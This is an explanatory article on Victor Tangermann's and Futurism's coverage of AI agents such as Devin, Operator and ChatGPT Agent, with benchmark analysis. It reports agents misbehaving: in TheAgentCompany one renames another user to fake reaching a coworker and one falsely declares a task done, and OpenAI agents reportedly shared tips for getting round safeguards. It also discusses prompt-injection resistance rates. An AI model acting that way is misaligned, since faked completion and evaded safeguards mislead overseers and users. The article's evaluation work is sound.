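# Victor Tangermann's Reporting on AI Agents and Their Failures

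## Tangermann, Futurism and the promise of AI workers

Victor Tangermann is a senior editor at Futurism, a technology news site based in New York. Between January 2025 and the autumn of 2026, he wrote a series of sceptical articles about AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) that has tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and takes many steps towards a goal on its own. Companies sell agents as software that can do a person's work. Tangermann mostly writes about cases where agents fail to do that work or do something their owners never wanted.

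Agents are a small part of Tangermann's job. On his author page, he writes that he started at Futurism in 2017 and has worked in design, writing and, increasingly, editing. He lists space exploration and advanced transport first among his interests, along with the regulation that lets such projects succeed or fail. He then mentions generative AI, particularly its effect on society, policy and democratic institutions. The short biography under his articles lists a similar mix: NASA and private space companies, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, AI, and technology and medical policy. So he covers agents as a generalist who follows technology companies and their promises, and he relies on other people's tests to judge how well agents work.

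Futurism began in 2017 with a grant from the Knight Foundation and now belongs to the media company Recurrent Ventures. Its *About Us* page describes a small team that publishes mostly news, with some features and the occasional opinion piece, and promises readers a "gimlet-eyed perspective". The page also warns that the site isn't the place to read about personal or "retail" technology. That is slightly at odds with Tangermann's 2026 articles, several of which are about assistants for consumers.

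### The news brief

Tangermann usually covers agents in news briefs, short articles that summarize and comment on a study, post or report that somebody else published first. For example, his January 2025 Futurism article on Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, is based on a write-up by Answer.AI, an independent research lab whose staff had spent a month trying Devin out. Tangermann credits The Register, another technology news site, with spotting the write-up.

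In *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, Tangermann added context to the lab's findings. He gave Devin's price, revisited the company's launch claims, cited a programmer's video from the previous spring that attacked one of Cognition's demonstrations, and connected the findings to talk at the time about replacing engineers with AI. He did no testing, and the article includes no comment from Cognition. Futurism's contribution was mainly selection and tone. The Answer.AI team wrote that Devin "rarely worked"; Futurism called it "astonishingly bad at its job", under the tag "Blame Devin". The article ends with a "More on" link to an earlier Futurism story about a chief executive who had boasted of replacing workers with AI and now feared for his own job. These connections present one lab's poor results from a month with one product as part of a larger story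 about AI and jobs.

This kind of article can be useful when its source is weak. In January 2025, Mike Allen and Jim VandeHei of the news outlet Axios wrote that an AI company, which they strongly hinted was OpenAI, was about to unveil "PhD-level super-agents". In *Rumors Swirl That OpenAI Is About to Reveal a “PhD-Level” Human-Tier Intelligence*, Tangermann pointed out that OpenAI had announced a partnership with Axios only the week before. He also quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had recently complained in public about vague AI hype. Both facts help readers judge how far to trust the column, and Tangermann didn't need inside access to find them. Fortune (2025) reported on 20 January that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was himself telling excited fans to lower their expectations.

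Other parts of that article are less careful. Tangermann wrote that AI models still put hallucinations (false or invented statements presented as fact) into their text and code, and that human PhD students either never make such mistakes or catch them quickly. This overestimates PhD students. He also wrote that every AI system so far got stuck on complex problems with many steps. That objection is much stronger, and simple arithmetic can make it precise.

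For all his jokes, Tangermann commits himself to less than the headlines suggest. In the article on the rumour, he writes that it "remains to be seen" whether reality will catch up with the hype, and in the one on Devin he says the same about whether an AI assistant will ever competently replace a software engineer. He makes few forecasts, but a reader can check whether he reported his sources fairly and whether the failures he chose to write about were typical of agents at the time.

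By the autumn of 2026, the form of the articles had hardly changed, though their sources had. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has a Major Problem*, based his case against Meta's personal assistant Muse on an Axios piece about how few ordinary people want one. A week later, Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified*, relied on the posts and screenshots of a single investor whose agent had shared his bank balances with colleagues. One man's screenshots can show that a failure happened, but not how often it happens. Even a small count from a month of trials is far better evidence of that.

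### Who wrote what

Tangermann didn't write several of Futurism's best-known agent stories, though it is easy to credit him with them because the whole site shares the same mocking manner. Frank Landymore wrote much of the early coverage. On one archive page of Futurism's *ai agents* tag, all eight stories carry Landymore's byline. They run from Anthropic's release of a model that can operate a computer to LinkedIn's removal of profiles for AI "coworkers", and they include two on Operator, the web-browsing agent that OpenAI launched in January 2025. OpenAI folded Operator into the new ChatGPT Agent that July, and Landymore covered that product too, in *OpenAI’s New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food*. Searches turn up no article by Tangermann on either product. His closest piece is the one on the "super-agents" rumour.

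Joe Wilkins, who covers technology and labour for Futurism, wrote the widely shared story on how often agents fail at office work, *The Percentage of Tasks AI Agents Are Currently Failing At*. The site's *ai assistants* tag page lists Noor Al-Sibai's story about analysts who feared that successful agents would make the internet "go dark". It also lists three stories by Tangermann: the one on Devin, one on Goldman Sachs giving an AI assistant to around 10,000 employees, and one on Amazon's struggle to rid a new version of Alexa of hallucinations. In September 2026, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Denies Coverup*, wrote about the more alarming case of OpenAI agents that had used an obscure German wiki to swap tips for getting round safeguards. That month Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, wrote about agents that beg strangers for $20.

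### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the company's account of the model behind Operator, divides the loop into perception, reasoning and action. The developer guide OpenAI's *Computer use* sets out the same thing from the programmer's side. Put together, it goes like this:

1. A person gives the model a task in plain language, for example to put seven items on a shopping list in a to-do app.
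2. The model receives a screenshot, which shows it the current state of the screen.
3. It works out in writing what to do next, taking into account the earlier screenshots and its own earlier actions.
4. It returns one or more actions, such as a click at a certain spot or a line of typing.
5. An ordinary program carries out those actions on the computer, takes a new screenshot and sends it back.
6. The loop repeats until the model returns no further actions, either because it treats the task as finished or because it needs something from the user.

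The model only describes actions, and the program around it carries them out. A coding agent works in much the same way, except that much of what it reads is text, such as the contents of files or the error message from the last command. Devin has a browser, a code editor and a terminal (a window for typing commands to the computer), and people talk to it through the workplace chat service Slack.

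The loop makes an agent much more useful than a chatbot, and also more fragile. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user can read it and throw it away. An agent builds its next step on the last one. Say that it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, that a task takes 20 steps, that errors strike independently of each other, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

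0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So an agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes only about 36 percent of 20-step tasks and about 8 percent of 50-step tasks. If its reliability at each step rises to 99 percent, it completes about 82 percent of the 20-step tasks. A small improvement in each step can therefore turn a mostly useless product into a mostly useful one, which is one reason a verdict on agents can go out of date so fast.

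The calculation leaves out recovery. A person who clicks the wrong button usually notices and goes back, and an agent has the same chance because it sees a new screenshot after its actions. If it repairs half of its errors before they do any harm, only 2.5 percent of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the success rate on the 20-step task rises from 36 to about 60 percent. If it repairs four errors in five, the rate is 82 percent, the same as if each step had been 99 percent reliable. Recovery takes extra steps, and OpenAI reported that its model scored better on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) when it had more steps to work with. That result is expected if recovery matters, though some of the gain may come from tasks too long to finish under the lower limit.

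OpenAI's own small trials suggest that no single figure for reliability per step fits every task, and that 95 percent with no recovery is too pessimistic for easy work and too optimistic for hard work. Its model built a seven-item shopping list in the to-do app Todoist in all ten attempts. If the job takes a dozen actions, an agent with 95 percent reliability per step and no way to recover from errors would have about one chance in 500 of succeeding all ten times. The same model succeeded in only four of ten attempts to format text in an unfamiliar web editor. In a search for a London concert hall, its success rate rose from three in ten to eight in ten when the request specified the hours and which filters to check.

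Errors aren't independent either. An agent that misreads a request at the start will tend to keep misreading it, and looking at the screen again doesn't help when the screen shows what the agent expected to see. Some errors also can't be undone once the agent notices them, such as sending the wrong email. OpenAI therefore trained its model to ask the user before placing an order or sending a message. In Futurism's story on Operator, Landymore complained that this rather spoils the idea of an assistant that users can leave alone. He had a point, but an agent should ask before it does something it can't undo.

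### What the companies promised

Tangermann was reacting to promises made at the start of 2025. In a blog post that January, Altman wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. *The Intelligence Revolution* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the passage, in which Altman then turns to superintelligence and the abundance he expects from it. Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025) picked out the sentence about the workforce as the message for employees. Later that month, at the launch of Operator, Altman defined agents as systems that can do work for people independently. The programmer Willison recorded his words in *Introducing Operator*.

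Altman's claim about companies' output is bolder than his claim about agents joining the workforce, because a material change in what companies produce ought to be visible from outside. He qualified the workforce claim with "may" and "first," so it would come true if a handful of firms put an agent on the staff chart. Others in the industry were less careful. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the CES trade show that month that agents "are the new digital workforce" and would make a multitrillion-dollar industry, according to Fortune (2025). This is the idea of an agentic workforce, in which agents will do jobs that earlier software only helped employees do.

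Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the most specific promise. In the company's earnings call for the last quarter of 2024, he said he expected 2025 to be the year when it "becomes possible to build" an agent that codes and solves problems about as well as a good mid-level engineer (Meta, 2025). He thought that whichever company got there first would have a meaningful advantage in AI research. Fortune (2025) printed the same remarks on 30 January. Asked about the prediction later in the call, Zuckerberg added a caveat that was less widely reported. He did not expect to see an AI engineer that year that was "extremely widely deployed, changing all of development", according to the notes on InvestmentWiki's *Meta Platforms:Quarterly Results/2024 Q4*.

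Tangermann's version is stronger. In the Devin article, he writes that Zuckerberg announced that he "intends to replace" mid-level engineers with AI as soon as that year. Tangermann had already written about executives keen to replace such engineers in his article on the Axios rumour, which came out before the earnings call, so he can't have got the idea by misquoting the call. Still, Zuckerberg predicted on the call only that an agent as good as a mid-level engineer would be built, not that the engineers would be dismissed.

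A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport treated the workforce prediction as a failure in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* He paired Altman's sentence with a similar one from Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, who had said that in 2025 ChatGPT would go from being clever to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Newport's question covers only 2025, so the answer doesn't settle the matter for 2026. But people could already test the claim about engineers in January 2025, because Cognition was selling Devin as the "first AI software engineer" for $500 a month.

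## Devin, the "first AI software engineer", from 2024 to 2026

Cognition announced Devin on 12 March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, chief executive Scott Wu (2024) called it "a tireless, skilled teammate" that could plan and carry out jobs requiring thousands of decisions. Devin used its terminal, code editor and browser inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the user's machine. Wu didn't say which language models it ran on. That September, in *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024), Cognition described Devin as a "compound AI system" that uses many separate calls to language models to plan, act, evaluate and use tools.

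Wu claimed that Devin could "build and deploy apps end to end". His example was a website that simulates the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. Devin built a working site, added features on request and put it online, though the Game of Life is a very common programming exercise. In *On Devin*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz assumed that all such demonstrations were "supremely cherry-picked", but he still thought Devin was far better than earlier systems at carrying out tasks with many steps and fixing its own mistakes.

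### What 13.86 percent meant

Cognition also published a score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from popular open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the pull request (a proposed change to the project's code) that resolved it. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write its own change. It succeeds only if all the project's tests for that task pass afterwards, including at least one that failed before.

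According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), the company tested Devin on 570 tasks, a random quarter of the benchmark, with a limit of 45 minutes each. Devin solved 79, or 13.86 percent, with a sampling margin of about three percentage points either way. The best earlier results were 1.96 percent for a model working with a separate search program and 4.80 percent for a model told which files to edit. Cognition acknowledged that neither was strictly comparable, since Devin could move freely around the whole project. Devin could also run code and try again, and 72 percent of its successes took more than ten minutes.

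The scoring was sometimes harsh. In one task, Devin had to add an option to a set of dataset loaders. It changed several but missed two, and received no credit. Another task required an error message whose exact wording nobody could have guessed from the issue. Still, Devin failed about six in seven issues on the test that Cognition chose to advertise.

### The Upwork video

Wu wrote that Devin could do "real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelancers, and Cognition released a video of it working on one. In April 2024, Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, criticized the video in detail. Larson writes in *The ultimate dev skill is integration testing* that Brown has worked as a developer for more than 37 years, at companies including Amazon and IBM.

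Brown's main complaint was that Cognition had been dishonest. It had said viewers would watch Devin get paid for doing work, but the video didn't show that. Devin hadn't done the advertised job either. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, the client wanted "detailed instructions" for running some existing computer-vision models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the advertisement, which didn't mention the instructions, and told it to figure things out. Devin then wrote and debugged code the client hadn't requested, and one of the bugs it fixed was in a file it had created. Brown worked out what the client needed in about half an hour, while Devin's session stretched over many hours.

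Even so, Brown called Devin's work "kind of impressive". It had got unfamiliar software running and kept going after errors, which few programs could do in early 2024. Cognition was largely to blame for Devin not delivering what the client wanted, because it never gave Devin the request.

### The Answer.AI trial

Devin went on general sale on 10 December 2024, as Cognition announced at the time. Within a month, a team at Answer.AI had published a much better test than the video. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, described 20 tasks, nearly all of them jobs that came up in their own work. They began with a simple one, transferring data from the note-taking service Notion to a Google spreadsheet, and gave Devin more as their hopes rose. They describe no method of sampling, and the person who set a task seems to have judged the result. Sorted by the headings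 in their appendix, the results look like this:

| Kind of task | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Do research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 14 |

Devin did best when it built something from scratch. It failed all five attempts to change an existing project, which is a large part of what software engineers do. With only five attempts, this could be bad luck, but the team plausibly attributed some of the failures to Devin's inability to handle nbdev, a tool the team relied on for writing software in notebooks. At least three of the failures involved nbdev, though leaving those three out raises the overall success rate only from 15 to 18 percent.

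The judging was generous in places. Devin's research on how to build a Discord bot counted as a success even though the code wasn't fully correct, because the person who asked only wanted the general idea. A security review counted as inconclusive because Devin found some real weaknesses and invented others.

Husain and colleagues give times for only a few tasks. The Notion job took about an hour and needed just a few minutes of human attention. Whitaker had Devin build a planet tracker using only his phone. Other tasks that looked simple took days. One team member spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a feature, gave up, and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes. The team also couldn't predict which tasks Devin would complete, so they couldn't limit it to those.

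The longest struggle they describe involved Railway, a service for putting applications online. A team member asked Devin to put several applications into a single Railway deployment so that they could share a local database for testing. Railway doesn't allow this, but Devin spent more than a day trying various approaches and hallucinated Railway features.

This is a natural way for an agent's loop to go wrong. After each failed attempt, the agent sees an error and looks for a way round it. That persistence is useful when the goal is possible, and it probably helped Devin on SWE-bench. When the goal is impossible, the agent treats every error as another obstacle and continues until the model concludes that it should stop. A competent engineer would at some point suspect the request itself, check Railway's documentation and go back to the person who asked. The team member later admitted that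 the task was ill-defined and marked it inconclusive. That seems fair, since Devin couldn't have finished the task, but Devin still deserves blame for taking more than a day without finding that out.

### What Tangermann made of it

Tangermann took the count of results, the complaint about unpredictability and the Railway story from Answer.AI. He calculated the 15 percent success rate himself. He also included the words "kind of impressive" from Brown's video, which was fair of him.

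He was less careful with the details. Tangermann wrote that Devin was asked to deploy several applications to Railway, but not that they had to share a single deployment or that Answer.AI had marked the task inconclusive. Deploying several applications sounds routine, so readers can't tell why the task was impossible. He also wrote that both Answer.AI and Brown had found Devin far slower than "any human coder", but Answer.AI made one such direct comparison, and its Notion job saved the user time. The headline's "vast majority" is also a stretch, because Devin clearly failed 14 of 20 tasks, or 70 percent, and the figure reaches 85 percent only if the inconclusive ones are included.

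Tangermann left out two facts that affect the larger argument. Cognition's own launch post reported that Devin solved under 14 percent of SWE-bench issues, so anyone who had read it closely should have expected frequent failure, and a success rate of 15 percent was no great surprise. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, since the tasks and the version of Devin were different. Tangermann also didn't mention that Answer.AI's team liked other AI coding tools. They preferred Cursor, an editor in which the programmer directs the AI step by step. They were happy to let AI write code but objected to leaving the software alone for hours.

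Tangermann left open whether AI could replace engineers "in such a tight time frame — or even at all". Zuckerberg's promise for 2025 made the time frame worth discussing, and one month with one product is decent evidence about it, but almost none about whether AI could ever replace engineers.

### How much 20 tasks can prove

Suppose that the 20 tasks were a random draw from all the jobs that such a team might give Devin. The usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval gives

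0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.15 ± 0.16

The lower end is below zero, which is impossible, so the formula doesn't suit a sample this small. Wilson's method works better. It includes every true success rate *p* for which the observed 15 percent lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/20). This gives a range of about 5 to 36 percent, or about 15 to 52 percent if all three inconclusive results count as successes. The team would have needed about 200 tasks to estimate a rate near 15 percent to within five percentage points.

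The trial supports the claim that Devin failed most jobs of this kind, even on a generous reading, but it doesn't establish a precise figure of 15 percent. The interval accounts only for chance, and the bigger concern is that the trial covered one team, whose jobs, tools and habits may have been unusual.

A second small test eases that worry a little. In *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at Liquid AI gave Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application and spent $212 in credits. Devin fully completed one, the simplest, and partly completed another. Liquid AI still kept its subscription. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same engineer advised expecting Devin to do 30 to 50 percent of the work and splitting large jobs into smaller ones. A tool like that can be worth paying for even if it rarely finishes jobs alone.

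Cognition doesn't seem to have replied to Answer.AI publicly. The closest thing to an answer is a feature in Devin 2.1, released in May 2025, that rates Devin's confidence in a task as green, yellow or red. This directly addresses the team's complaint about predictability if red tasks do fail more often than green ones.

### Sales up to December 2026

Cognition had announced $21 million in funding at Devin's launch. Its three rounds of 2026 were of another order:

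| Date | Raised | Valuation | Annual revenue run-rate | Valuation divided by run-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May | over $1 billion | $26 billion | $492 million | about 53 |
| 8 September | over $2 billion | $48 billion | almost $900 million | about 53 |
| 3 December | over $3 billion | $78 billion | over $1.4 billion | about 56 |

The figures come from Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) and *Do it all with Devin* (2026), and the December announcement by Cognition (2026). Cognition (2026) reported passing a run-rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, of $1 billion on 25 September. In *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple*, Dina (2026) pointed out that the valuation had only kept pace with revenue between May and September, so investors were paying about the same price per dollar of sales. Some of those sales may come from Windsurf, a code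 editor that Cognition also owns.

Devin's customers include Nvidia, Goldman Sachs, Mercedes-Benz, NASA and the US Navy. The best-documented case is Citigroup, where 14,000 engineers use Devin. In *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*, Shao (2026) quotes Citi's chief executive, Jane Fraser, as saying on an earnings call that the bank had brought work in-house and cut spending on technology vendors by 30 percent in a year. Her statement is stronger evidence than a testimonial on Cognition's site, because a bank has to answer to its shareholders for such claims. It suggests that Devin helped Citi's own engineers take over work from outside suppliers. Some of those suppliers' engineers may have lost work as a result, although Cognition says it aims to expand what people can do without "replacing meaningful work".

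None of this gives a success rate. Big companies can buy a tool that fails often if its successes are valuable enough, as Liquid AI did on a small scale. In May, Cognition said that Devin committed 89 percent of the code its own engineers produced, but that figure doesn't show how often they discarded or corrected Devin's work. In December, Cognition said that the number of Devin's pull requests merged each day had risen 95 percent since September. This is closer to a measure of quality, because someone has to accept each pull request, but the number would also rise if more people used Devin and the share accepted stayed the same.

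A survey behind Cognition's new alliance with the consulting firm McKinsey shows that the benefits of AI can be uneven. *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies* (Dina, 2026) reports that McKinsey asked 334 product and engineering leaders about AI in general. Productivity more than doubled in the top quarter of organizations and fell in 30 percent. Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at McKinsey, said that until late 2025 many AI coding tools were useful only for narrow tasks. McKinsey now helps to sell Devin, so his statement is fairly strong support for Tangermann's scepticism in January 2025.

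Cognition is giving its agents longer jobs. In November 2026 it launched Devin Bots, which manage teams of Devin agents on a project for days or weeks. A Bot can build an Android version of an iPhone app and keep updating it as the original changes. The company says a Bot contacts people when it gets stuck or needs a decision, which is what Devin should have done over Railway. Customers can also give each Bot a budget. Cognition still promises in *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer* that Devin "won't stop until the PR is ready to merge", even though Answer.AI's problem with Devin was that it wouldn't stop.

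### Good enough to merge?

Cognition has also built FrontierCode, a demanding test of coding models. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argued that benchmarks like SWE-bench check only whether code works, and cited experiments in which models' passing solutions often weren't good enough for maintainers to accept. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote FrontierCode's tasks from their own projects and set out what they would require before merging a change. A solution that breaks any essential requirement scores zero, while the others earn points for things such as style, good tests and staying within the task. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8 percent on the full set of 150.

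The October version has larger tasks and stricter requirements. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8. A passing solution can still lose points, so Opus 5.5 must have met all the essential requirements in at least 45.5 percent of its attempts. Cognition concluded that software engineering by agents "remains far from solved", because models still struggle to infer what users want and to foresee the consequences of their changes. The benchmark now checks for faults such as fixing a bug in one place and leaving the same bug in another. Devin made a similar mistake in 2024, when it missed two of the dataset loaders.

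Cognition has a commercial reason to say that models alone fall short, since it sells a product built around them. But its own model, SWE-2, scored 23.9 percent and came sixth of the eight models listed, so the test doesn't appear rigged in the company's favour. FrontierCode doesn't measure Devin itself, which combines several models and can ask its user questions.

Outside researchers have studied Devin through its public pull requests. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers 7,156 pull requests from five agents. Only Devin's acceptance rate rose steadily, by 0.77 percent a week over 32 weeks, or about 25 percentage points in all if the weekly figure is in points. Devin still trailed most of its rivals in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026). The odds that maintainers merged a pull request were about seven times as high for Claude as for Devin, nearly four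 times for OpenAI's Codex and over twice for Cursor. If maintainers merged 50 percent of Devin's pull requests, odds seven times as high would mean they merged about 88 percent of Claude's. Devin did better than GitHub's Copilot in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), where Copilot came last at 45 percent.

These comparisons may be unfair to Devin. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Devin and Copilot open pull requests from their own bot accounts, whereas Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. That developer may discard bad work before anyone else sees it, and maintainers may trust a colleague's name more than a bot's. The agents were also mostly working on different code, since only 8.3 percent of the projects received pull requests from more than one of the five. Acceptance doesn't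 prove that anyone checked the code carefully, because only 39.7 percent of the agents' pull requests drew a review or comment from another account.

All four studies predate Devin Bots. Searches turn up no independent test of the Devin that Cognition was selling in late 2026, though Answer.AI's appendix describes its 20 tasks in enough detail for another team to repeat most of them.

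## Browser and office agents under test, 2025 to 2026

Devin works mainly on code, while OpenAI built Operator for everyday tasks on the web. OpenAI released it to Pro subscribers in the United States on 23 January 2025. Operator used websites the way a person does, so shops and restaurants didn't have to build special connections for it. In its launch announcement, OpenAI suggested using it to order groceries, fill in forms and book a campsite. The company also admitted that Operator had trouble with slideshows and calendars, which could limit its usefulness for office work.

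That May, OpenAI (2025) replaced the model behind Operator with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report that came with the July merger, lists what ChatGPT Agent added to Operator's browser: a research tool that searches the web in many steps and writes reports, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. ChatGPT Agent could therefore read a user's files, analyse their data and make a spreadsheet or slides.

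OpenAI said both products asked for confirmation before important actions mainly because the model might make a mistake, such as buying the wrong thing, or fall for a prompt injection. In a prompt injection, a web page or email contains instructions that the agent wrongly follows. OpenAI warned that an injection could do more harm to users of ChatGPT Agent, because that agent had more tools at once. Both products also had a "watch mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as email, if the user stopped paying attention.

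### The 13 percent figure

The day after Operator's launch, Keegan's *OpenAI’s “Operator” is here to slowly take over your computer* (2025) reported that Operator had made a "consequential mistake" 13 percent of the time in early testing. The number comes from OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), but it isn't the rate of consequential mistakes.

OpenAI ran the model, without safeguards, on 100 prompts that resembled what it expected people to ask for. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight within a few minutes. The other five were possibly severe or to some degree irreversible: an email to the wrong person, two cases of labels wrongly removed from emails in bulk, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and the wrong item in a food order. The rate of consequential errors was therefore 5 percent, but with only 100 prompts, Wilson's method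 gives a range of about 2 to 11 percent.

Keegan wrote further down that some of the mistakes were easy to reverse and that OpenAI's safeguards had cut the error rate by about 90 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz read the card more carefully and gave both figures, 13 percent for all errors and 5 percent for serious ones.

Both figures were measured without the safeguards in the product that people could use. If the 90 percent reduction applied evenly, five serious errors in 100 tasks would become one in 200. That reduction would depend on attentive users, because a confirmation prevents harm only if the user spots the mistake, and a wrong date on a reminder is easy to approve by accident. On 607 test tasks, the model also requested confirmation in only 92 percent of the cases where it should have.

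Later versions did about as well overall and very well on the most consequential actions. OpenAI measured a rate of 94 percent for the o3 version of Operator, which asked before every financial transaction in the test. ChatGPT Agent's rate was 91 percent, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because of flaws in the test. Its rate was at least 99.9 percent for payments, changes to who can open a document and high-stakes messages.

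ChatGPT Agent did less well against prompt injections. In one set of attacks designed to make it fetch private data and send it out, the model resisted 67 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the o3 Operator. Those figures exclude OpenAI's other defences, such as a separate program that watches for attacks. Still, a model that fails to resist a third of such attacks shouldn't send emails without the user's approval.

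### Does checking defeat the purpose?

In his Futurism article on ChatGPT Agent, Landymore called the need for approval "unequivocally a good thing" for safety. But he repeated his complaint about Operator that an agent is of little use if people can't leave it unattended, and he described the technology as "too dumb and too powerful to just let loose".

How much work such an agent saves depends on the kind of checking it needs. Approving a finished grocery order takes a few seconds, and the user can do something else while the agent fills the basket. Landymore made fun of a cupcake order that took ChatGPT Agent almost an hour, but OpenAI's research lead, Isa Fulford, said it was still easier than ordering them herself. That is reasonable if she spent the hour on something else. In watch mode, the user has to keep looking at the screen and might as well do the clicking. Keegan expected people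 to spend more time babysitting Operator than the task would take.

Landymore's best example comes from OpenAI's own demonstration, in which ChatGPT Agent planned a trip to every Major League Baseball stadium and put one of the stops in the Gulf of Mexico. Some of the game times also appeared to be wrong. Asking the user for confirmation wouldn't have helped, because the agent wasn't buying or sending anything. The stop in the Gulf is easy to notice, but to find all the errors, the user would have had to check every stadium and game, which is much of the work of planning the trip.

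OpenAI's argument for having users confirm an agent's actions therefore holds for actions that are hard to undo and quick to check. Confirmation helps little with research and planning, where the user needs the agent to be right in the first place.

### A simulated office

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, measured how often agents get office work right. The researchers built an imaginary software company with its own internal websites for code, documents, project plans and chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, played the agent's coworkers, each with a name, a role and a set of responsibilities. The 175 tasks came from software engineering, project management, data science, administration, human resources and finance, and some required the agent to get information from a coworker.

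Each task had several checkpoints worth a certain number of points. The success rate counted only tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint. A second score gave partial credit:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, 0 if not)

An agent that earned four points out of five would get 0.4 for the task. The fifth point would take it to 1.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, completing 53 of the 175 tasks (30.3 percent) and scoring 39.3 percent with partial credit. It averaged about 27 steps and $4.20 per task. With 175 tasks, the margin of error on the success rate is about seven percentage points either way, so the figure is much more precise than Answer.AI's 15 percent for Devin.

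The agents did better at software engineering than at administration or finance, although many people would find programming harder. Xu and colleagues suspected that developers had concentrated on coding, which has well-known benchmarks and plenty of public training data, whereas companies keep their spreadsheets and expense forms private.

A new employee would rarely make some of these mistakes. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, was told Chen Xinyi, and then declared the task finished without contacting her. Others couldn't close a welcome message that covered the document site. In the most worrying case, an agent couldn't find the person it needed to ask on the chat system, so it renamed another user to match, which a careless check would have missed.

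The test could understate or overstate how well agents do office work. Xu and colleagues didn't have people attempt the tasks, so nobody knows whether a human would have scored 100 percent or 80. But the tasks were fairly straightforward and had clear goals, because a program had to mark most of them. *WorkWorlds* (2026) adds that the environment starts afresh for each task and that the company has no history of past operations, whereas a good part of a real office job is knowing what happened last month.

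### What Wilkins reported

Wilkins based his Futurism article on this paper. He correctly wrote that the best agent failed 70 percent of the time. He also gave failure rates of 91.4 percent for GPT-4o and 98.3 percent for Amazon's Nova Pro, which match the paper's success rates of 8.6 and 1.7 percent. He dated the paper to May 2025, though it first appeared in December 2024. He probably meant a later version, since Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't exist when the first one came out.

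Wilkins made one small arithmetic error. He wrote that partial credit brought Gemini's failure rate down to 61.7 percent, but 100 minus 39.3 is 60.7. Calling the result a failure rate is more misleading, because the partial-credit score counts only half of the points earned on an unfinished task, however close it is to completion. Doubling 39.3 and subtracting 30.3, the percentage of tasks Gemini completed, removes that penalty and gives the average share of points it earned, about 48 percent. Wilkins's headline was about completed tasks, and 30 percent is the right figure for an agent that is supposed to work alone.

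Wilkins also reported a forecast by the consulting firm Gartner that companies would cancel over 40 percent of their agent projects by 2027 because of runaway costs, unclear business value and security risks. Gartner complained about "agent washing", in which sellers rename existing products as agents, and estimated that "only about 130" of the thousands of supposed agents were real.

The forecast can't be checked yet, and it is weaker evidence about agents than it seems, because a company may cancel a project when the agent fails or when it finds a cheaper one. Agent washing bears directly on Wilkins's argument. If most products sold as agents aren't agents, some disappointed customers have never tried one, and their disappointment is poor evidence about Gemini or Operator.

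### Real freelance jobs

TheAgentCompany's researchers drew its tasks from their own experience, published lists of job duties and brainstorming with language models. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects that people had already completed, mostly for pay, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects included animated advertisements, architectural plans, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

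Each agent got the client's brief and files and had to produce the finished work. Three human evaluators then compared the result with the professional's version and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's, so there is no partial credit.

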